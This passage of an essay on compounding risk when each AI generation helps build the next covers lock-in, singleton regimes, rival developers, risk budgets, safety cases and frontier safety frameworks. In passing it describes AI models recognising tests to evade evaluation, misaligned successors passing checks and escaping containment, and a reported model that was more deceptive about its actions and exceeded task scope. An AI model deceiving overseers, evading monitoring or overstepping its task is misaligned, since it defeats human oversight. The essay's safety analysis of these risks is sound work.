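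Such permanence may not be desirable. Exact preservation also preserves mistakes, so if A's values were slightly wrong, later generations would lose the chance to correct them. Finnveden and colleagues count the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. They also see a case for making some things last, such as basic rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They suggest an institution that resists every change except those it endorses, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. This seems much better than freezing one generation's opinions, but it makes drift possible again. Someone has to decide whether a new view results from reflection or from manipulation, and a far more capable AI might be very good at making one look like the other.

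### A single regime

An institution able to stop all rivals would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is lock-in?* reports Jess Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. A regime might also end the chain without fixing its values for ever, by preventing anyone from building systems it considered unsafe.

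Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks what such a regime would have to be like. By a regime he means whichever people, institutions or AI systems control transformative AI (TAI). Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, sets five conditions:

- exclusivity: the regime keeps out anyone who would use the technology to cause havoc;
- benevolence: it tries to bring about a good and stable future;
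- stability: nobody overthrows it, and it does not degenerate;
- alignment: its own AI does not cause major risks;
- resilience: it can respond to disasters and survive them.

Only the fourth is the technical problem of alignment. Casper considers the rest largely a matter of governance, and none of it looks easy. On exclusivity, he notes that five rival developers released AI image or video generators between April and November 2022. A leading company has few legal ways to exclude competitors, because espionage is illegal and antitrust law limits what it can do to them. On benevolence, he cites the fossil fuel industry as evidence that companies will pursue profit even when it harms the planet.

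Casper's most durable example of a stable regime is the republic of Venice, which lasted about 1,100 years. A regime with that average lifespan would have about a 63% chance of lasting 500 years. Its chance of collapsing each year would be about 0.09%, which is close to Clark's figure for a handoff. A regime's collapse need not be a catastrophe, but it could allow dangerous development to restart, so a single regime may replace one compounding risk with another.

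Finnveden and colleagues would answer that history is a poor guide here. States have fallen to foreign invasion, internal revolt, succession problems and new technology. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, and one that relied on loyal AI would not depend on soldiers who might rebel or leaders who age. But the same features would make a bad regime almost impossible to remove, so they strengthen the case for stability while making it much worse if the regime is not benevolent.

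One commenter on Casper's post doubted that this problem was specific to AI. The commenter argued that if future technologies make irreversible destruction steadily easier, the world has to learn to govern destructive technology in general. The commenter thought that misalignment could itself be catastrophic, but that solving it would gain an unknown amount of time before the next danger, which might be a destructive physical technology that AI had made accessible. The longer that danger took to arrive, the more political change could happen first. Casper replied that many useful measures are specific to AI and somewhat neglected, but took no position on whether the problem was mainly about AI or about destructive technology in general.

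This reply supports part of the one-transition view, because solving alignment could end the danger from misaligned successors even if other dangers remained. Nielsen is more pessimistic about the time gained. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever controls it. Superintelligence might help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Nielsen also argues that alignment work makes AI products more attractive and so hastens such discoveries. He concedes that someone in 5000 BCE might have thought widespread destruction was inevitable if each person gained a thousand times as much destructive power. Instead, he acknowledges, laws and institutions improved, but he doesn't think anyone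 should assume they will improve fast enough again.

### Rival chains

Without a regime that covers every developer, one developer's decision to stop leaves the other chains running. Suppose five companies each go through 100 handoffs, every handoff has a 0.1% risk of failure, and a failure in any chain is a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of surviving all 500 handoffs is 61%. If one company stops after ten, the total falls to 410 and the chance of survival rises only to 66%. If all five stop after ten, the chance is 95%.

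This exaggerates the benefit of stopping rivals if the companies use similar methods, because their failures would then share causes. A follower may also learn from the leader's mistakes, and an aligned AI in one chain might contain a misaligned AI in another. But rivalry could just as easily raise the risk of each handoff, because a company that waits to check B may lose its lead. The earlier stopping rule, which compares B's risk with its benefits, is particularly hard for one company to use if a competitor will build B anyway. By stopping, the company would give up the benefits without removing the risk.

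Rival chains could be dangerous even if no handoff failed. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that developers build AGIs that follow human orders. Unless someone prevents it, more and more people obtain AGIs that can improve themselves. One of these people could order an AGI to hide, build up its abilities and attack before anyone else does. The essay describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, in which everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has reason to strike first. It concludes that humanity could probably survive with a handful of such systems controlled by a few governments, "but not indefinitely".

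The essay compares AGI to nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess. Nine states form 36 pairs that might come into conflict, whereas 30 would form 435. Every additional holder also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. The essay therefore expresses hope that the first governments to control AGI will declare a global moratorium, use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough for others to accept the moratorium.

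One commenter found a tension in this argument. If the first attacker can win, the first group with AGI can also stop everyone else from building it, so preventing the spread should not be so hard. The essay's author replied that the worst people would be the most willing to attack, while more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction. That answers the objection only if the responsible groups hesitate. The essay also assumes that attack is much easier than defence once AGI exists. It gives plausible reasons for this but no strong evidence. If defence proved equally easy, the spread of AGI would be less dangerous, though every new developer would still add handoffs.

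### Endless chains and chains of unknown length

Even if none of these endings is certain, the chain may still end. A constant risk in each generation makes catastrophe certain in an endless chain, but a chain that ends at some unknown point has a much better chance of avoiding it.

Suppose that each handoff has a probability p of catastrophe and that, if it succeeds, there is a probability q that the chain then ends safely, for instance because a moratorium takes hold. If both stay constant, the chance that the chain reaches a safe end is

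q × (1 − p) / (p + q − pq),

or roughly q / (p + q) when both are small. The table uses Clark's 0.1% for p.

| Chance of a safe end after each sound handoff | Average length if nothing goes wrong | Chance of reaching a safe end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 handoffs | 99% |
| 1% | 100 handoffs | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 handoffs | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 handoffs | 9% |

Uncertainty about the chain's length raises the chance of survival somewhat. A chain sure to last exactly 1,000 handoffs would have a 37% chance of survival, compared with 50% for one that lasts 1,000 on average, because the second might end early. But if there is a 20% chance that the chain has no safe end and the risk never falls, the overall chance of survival can't exceed 80%, however early the chain ends in the other cases.

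An endless chain is also hard to defend as a forecast. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. They count human extinction as one way of settling the future, so this doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It does suggest that the important comparison is between the risk of each handoff and the chance, at each handoff, that the chain stops safely. When both are 0.1%, the chance of a safe end is 50%. Halving the risk or doubling the chance of stopping safely raises it to about 67%.

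## What a finite risk budget has to cover

A society can decide how much total risk it will accept, although nobody knows how long the chain of AI generations will last. Toby Ord proposes such a limit in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He wants humanity to reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He argues that this requires a strict risk budget over the entire future, which he describes as a non-renewable resource that people must share with those who come after them.

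Ord asks only that existential risk keep falling, as he considers zero risk an impossible target. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk were 1% this century and fell by a tenth in each later one, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%. The risks in that series add up to 10%, and the risks in an endless chain of AI handoffs must also have a finite sum.

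Ord thinks falling risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some work, such as improving institutions and understanding the dangers better, lowers the risk in many centuries at once. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. A method for checking successors would also have lasting value if it kept working on more capable systems, but if each generation needs a new method, people have to do the work of lowering the risk again each time.

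### Dividing 1% among the handoffs

Suppose a society accepts a 1% total risk that a handoff somewhere in the chain ends in catastrophe. This is a strict limit, since Ord put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. If people expect ten handoffs and divide the budget equally, each handoff may carry a risk of about 0.1%, the same as in Clark's calculation. If the chain then runs to 100 handoffs at that risk, the total is about 9.5%, more than nine times what the society meant to accept, even if every developer kept to the per-handoff limit.

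Each handoff can be allowed to use half of the remaining risk budget, a rule that doesn't depend on a forecast. With a budget of 1%, the first handoff may carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and the tenth about 1 in 100,000. The total never exceeds 1%, even if the chain never ends. The table compares this rule with some others.

| Rule | 1st handoff | 10th handoff | 100th handoff | Total for an endless chain |
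|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| Half of what remains | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10³² | 1% |
| A tenth of what remains | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 34 million | 1% |
| 0.61% divided by the square of the handoff's number | 1 in 160 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1% |

Halving the allowed risk at each handoff is stricter than necessary. The last rule also keeps an endless chain within 1%, but it allows far more risk at the hundredth handoff and less from the second to the fifth. Under any rule, the allowed risk must shrink towards zero for an endless chain to fit any budget below 100%, so reliability has to keep rising.

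This can conflict with the cheapest way to divide the budget. Suppose that halving the risk of a handoff always doubles the cost of making it safe, but that some handoffs are harder than others. For a fixed number of handoffs, the total cost is lowest when each one's share of the risk is proportional to the square root of its difficulty, so a handoff that is four times as hard should get twice the risk. If more capable systems are harder to check, later handoffs should get larger shares. In an endless chain, however, later shares must eventually shrink, so the cost of each handoff would have to rise without limit unless better methods brought it down.

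### Why trials cannot show enough reliability

If a handoff fails with probability p, the chance of seeing n independent handoffs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, people need a record so long that a p of 0.1% would produce it less than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

Showing with 95% confidence that a handoff's chance of failure is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. If p is 0.1%, that means about 3,000 trials, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. At one handoff a month, 3,000 handoffs would take 250 years. Ten sound handoffs show only that the chance of failure is below about 26%, and 50 show that it is below about 6%. Under the halving rule, the tenth handoff would need about 300,000 trials.

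Even these numbers are too favourable, because they are calculated as if the handoffs were independent and alike. Most of any long record of handoffs would involve systems far weaker than the one in question.

Developers can run thousands of tests on a single successor, but those tests measure how often it misbehaves in a session, not how often successors turn out to be misaligned. As Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a problem may also be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Suppose B turns against its users in one session in 100,000. Then 3,000 test sessions would have a 97% chance of revealing nothing, but a million sessions of ordinary use would include about ten such cases. If B can tell when it is being tested, more test sessions of the same kind would reveal even less.

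### What a safety case for a handoff has to argue

Other industries face a similar problem, since nobody can crash thousands of airliners to measure how safe a design is. They often rely on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Test results are part of the evidence, but the argument also needs reasons to believe that they apply in that context.

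A safety case for B as a public chatbot could be sound and have no bearing on whether B is safe as the builder of C. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. For the handoff from A to B, the safety case would also need to cover what B will do during the development of C.

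One way to make the argument manageable is to break the risk into parts. Suppose the handoff's share of the budget is 0.1%. The developer might argue that B has at most a 5% chance of being misaligned, that independent checks would miss at most 20% of misaligned systems, and that containment and repair would fail in at most 10% of the cases the checks missed:

5% × 20% × 10% = 0.1%.

If there were no failures, 14 trials would support the figure for the checks with 95% confidence, and 29 would do the same for containment. Researchers could test the checks on models they had deliberately made misaligned, and the containment on models they had told to escape. The figure for B itself is the hardest to support, because it would take 59 comparable successors.

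The calculation only works if the developer measures each rate in the cases where the earlier protections have failed. A misaligned B capable of passing the checks may also be unusually good at escaping. Even if containment looked excellent against ordinary models, it might fail half the time against such a system. The total would then be 0.5%, five times the allowance.

Much of the evidence about B will come from A, so the case has to show how much of that evidence would hold up if A were mistaken or dishonest. It also has to give reasons for expecting B to judge C well, or leave that judgement to someone other than B. Because a fault is harder to repair once B has trained C, the developer should explain how long B will work under supervision before that training starts, and which earlier model or method people could return to.

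The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the case for B rests on a false theory, and that the risk of the handoff would then be 10%. This adds 0.1%, which doubles the risk in the example above. The same 0.1% would be about 100 times the whole allowance for the tenth handoff under the halving rule. Few arguments about a new technology deserve 99.999% confidence, so the allowances soon become smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

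An endless chain of AI generations can still fit the risk budget if one theory supports every handoff, because the handoffs then share the same doubt about whether the theory is correct. It is therefore discouraging that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* names "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to making safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company calls such cases an "aspirational north star", and they do seem far off.

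### What current limits apply to

A risk budget needs limits that can be added together over the whole chain of AI generations. Researchers, regulators and companies have so far proposed limits for shorter periods or smaller units.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set a risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time, and translate it into things they can measure. A limit per unit of time helps when development speeds up, because the risk allowed per handoff shrinks as handoffs become more frequent. If the tolerance is 0.1% a year and there are 12 handoffs a year, each may carry a risk of only about 1 in 12,000. A limit of 0.1% per model would let the risk reach 1.2% a year at the same pace. But the allowance renews every year, so 0.1% a year still permits a total risk of about 9.5% over a century.

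In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and colleagues compare two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as a cap on how much a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a system would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern what people want to avoid, but they are harder to evaluate reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

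That is sensible advice for judging a single model, since a company can test for an ability more easily than it can estimate a small probability. But it has a serious drawback for a chain of models, because knowing only that B and C each stayed below a capability threshold doesn't give people failure probabilities they can add up.

Capability thresholds nonetheless dominate current practice. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, companies assess each model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The capabilities to consider include automating AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise made AI self-improvement one of three capability categories the company tracks. A system that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before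 deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Both documents therefore address a model's possible part in building successors. But "sufficiently minimize" does not give an amount to subtract from a risk budget. The footnotes of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* define severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far less than extinction, so even a numerical estimate of severe harm would not be an estimate of catastrophe in the sense used here. The framework may not last much longer, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its rules.

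The timing of assessments also matters, because A can shape B without being released publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says evaluation typically takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to legal requirements in California and the EU, applies to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

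OpenAI's September guidelines apply earlier, to reinforcement learning. The company wants structured safety documentation before any such frontier run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include penalising models that exploit flaws in their training environments, tracking whether models recognise tests, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Another is to have AI agents help human reviewers clean the training data, which gives an existing model some influence over its successor.

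The same guidelines exclude internal and external deployment, so they would cover the training of B but not the everyday use of A to write B's code or run its tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he thinks it would be a huge improvement on current practice. The topics he lists include dissent, approval by senior leaders and the completeness of residual risks, but not a running total of risk across training runs.

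OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly fills the gap. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before external deployment. Since practical work at an AI company includes building the next model, the first review is the closest OpenAI's process comes to a check on the handoff between generations. OpenAI also says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

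| Approach | What the limit or review applies to | Whether it covers the model's part in building successors |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | a unit of time | if the developer includes it among the risks |
| Koessler and colleagues | one system | if the threshold includes it |
| EU Code of Practice | one model | yes, as a capability |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | one system | yes, as a capability |
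| OpenAI, September guidelines | one training run | not while the model is in use |
| OpenAI, November reviews | one model at each stage | indirectly, through internal deployment |

A count based on releases would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to thezvi, citing a Wall Street Journal article, it was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to exceed the scope of a task. This is good evidence that a company can catch a bad successor in time, but it also shows that reliability does not automatically rise from one generation to the next.

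OpenAI still hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training runs and later GPT-6 models. If the faults arose in the last stage of training, the later models may not inherit them. But a risk budget that counted only released models would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, even if a fault in its base model carried over to later models.

### Small increases against a moving baseline

Companies often measure a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline, because absolute risk is hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes this as generally sensible but raises concerns about using a competitor's model as the baseline. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to such comparisons, explicitly or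 implicitly. Some of these policies have since changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish this. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much risk it would add by relaxing its own safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold.

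The reasoning is weaker still for misalignment. A criminal who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second, but a second misaligned model adds another chance of losing control. Risk budgets also add up across rival chains, so five companies that each allowed a 1% risk could together impose a risk of almost 5% on everyone.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. One company's defection might lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or a series of small increases in risk might go unnoticed until they had added up to a large one. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, which would limit the erosion if OpenAI could verify that it was doing so.

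Gradual erosion can also happen within one company. The GovAI brief also mentions the company's own previous model as a baseline. Suppose the first handoff has a risk of 0.1%, and the company accepts each later one if it is at most 10% riskier than the last. No single increase looks alarming, but if each one is the full 10%, the fiftieth handoff carries a risk of nearly 11%. The chance of getting through all 50 is then about 30%, compared with 95% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%.

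A stricter principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This would prevent the slide, but it would not by itself keep the total risk from an endless chain of systems within a finite budget.

### Objections to a budget over the whole chain

A risk budget for the entire future mainly limits the people who use it first. It also seems to let people alive now decide how much risk their descendants may take. The people who face the fiftieth handoff will know far more about AI than anyone does today, and they may value its benefits differently, which is a good reason not to fix their share in advance. It is a much weaker reason to let today's developers use as much of the budget as they like, because a catastrophe at the second handoff would leave no one to make later decisions.

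Even for present choices, it is unclear who should set the limit. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that whether to pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". A democratic decision would have more legitimacy than a company's, but future people and the citizens of other countries would have no vote in it.

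A harder objection is that past risks may not matter once people have survived them. A carbon budget runs down because carbon dioxide stays in the air, but a catastrophe that didn't happen leaves nothing behind. If B has turned out to be sound, the decision about C should apparently depend only on future risks and benefits, and people could set a new budget at each handoff.

This reasoning is correct for any single decision. But if people follow it every time and accept a 1% risk at each handoff, the total risk over 100 handoffs is 63%. Someone who would have refused that risk at the start ends up accepting it one step at a time. People commit to a budget beforehand to avoid this, and it is only useful if they keep to it when the next step looks worthwhile on its own.

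The commitment can still respond to evidence. If a better inspection method shows that the handoff to B was much safer than people had thought, they can reasonably count less risk against the budget for it, provided they also count more when they discover that a handoff was more dangerous. Surviving a handoff is not enough to justify much of a reduction. In the earlier example, where it was equally likely that every handoff carried a 0.2% risk or that none carried any, one successful handoff lowers the estimated risk of the next from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

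According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Industry standards would raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what humans could understand.

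If each crossing counted as a handoff, minor releases would no longer inflate the number of generations. The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and fail to capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore build a much more capable successor without appearing to cross a limit. Adjustable limits also don't cap the total risk unless someone tracks how much of the risk budget each crossing has used.

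Another objection is that a risk budget for AI alone leaves out the dangers that AI might reduce. Suppose other threats carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and B would halve it for the next ten years. Without B, the total risk over the decade is about 2.0%. If the handoff to B carries a risk of 0.5%, the total with B is about 1.5%. A 0.1% cap on handoff risk would block the handoff even though it would lower the total risk.

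This is a strong reason to budget for all existential risks together, as Ord does. However, B should be compared with keeping A, not with having no AI. If A alone already lowers the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.12%, the total risk over the decade without B is about 1.2%, and building B raises it to 1.5%. The more good an aligned A can do, the less protection B is likely to add. Defenders of the one-transition view, who expect a lot from A, should therefore be especially reluctant to justify B this way.

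A risk cap with no time limit can still allow handoffs, even if each one carries a small unavoidable risk. An endless chain of such handoffs would break any cap below 100%, so the cap would forbid even the first one if people demanded a guarantee at the start that the whole chain would fit. But if the unavoidable risk were one in a million per handoff, a 1% budget would last for about 10,000 handoffs. People could go ahead with B and C and decide much later whether to stop, as long as they could still stop then.

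Natural dangers create a similar problem for a budget that covers all risks. If asteroids and volcanoes together carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, they would use up a 1% budget in about 10,000 years, whatever AI developers did. A time limit would make the budget easier to apply, but it would also encourage people to postpone dangerous steps until just after the limit expired. Capping the risk at 1% in every 50-year period would remove most of that incentive. But the total risk could still reach about 18% over a thousand years, so the cap could serve only as a temporary limit while people looked for a safe way to end the chain.
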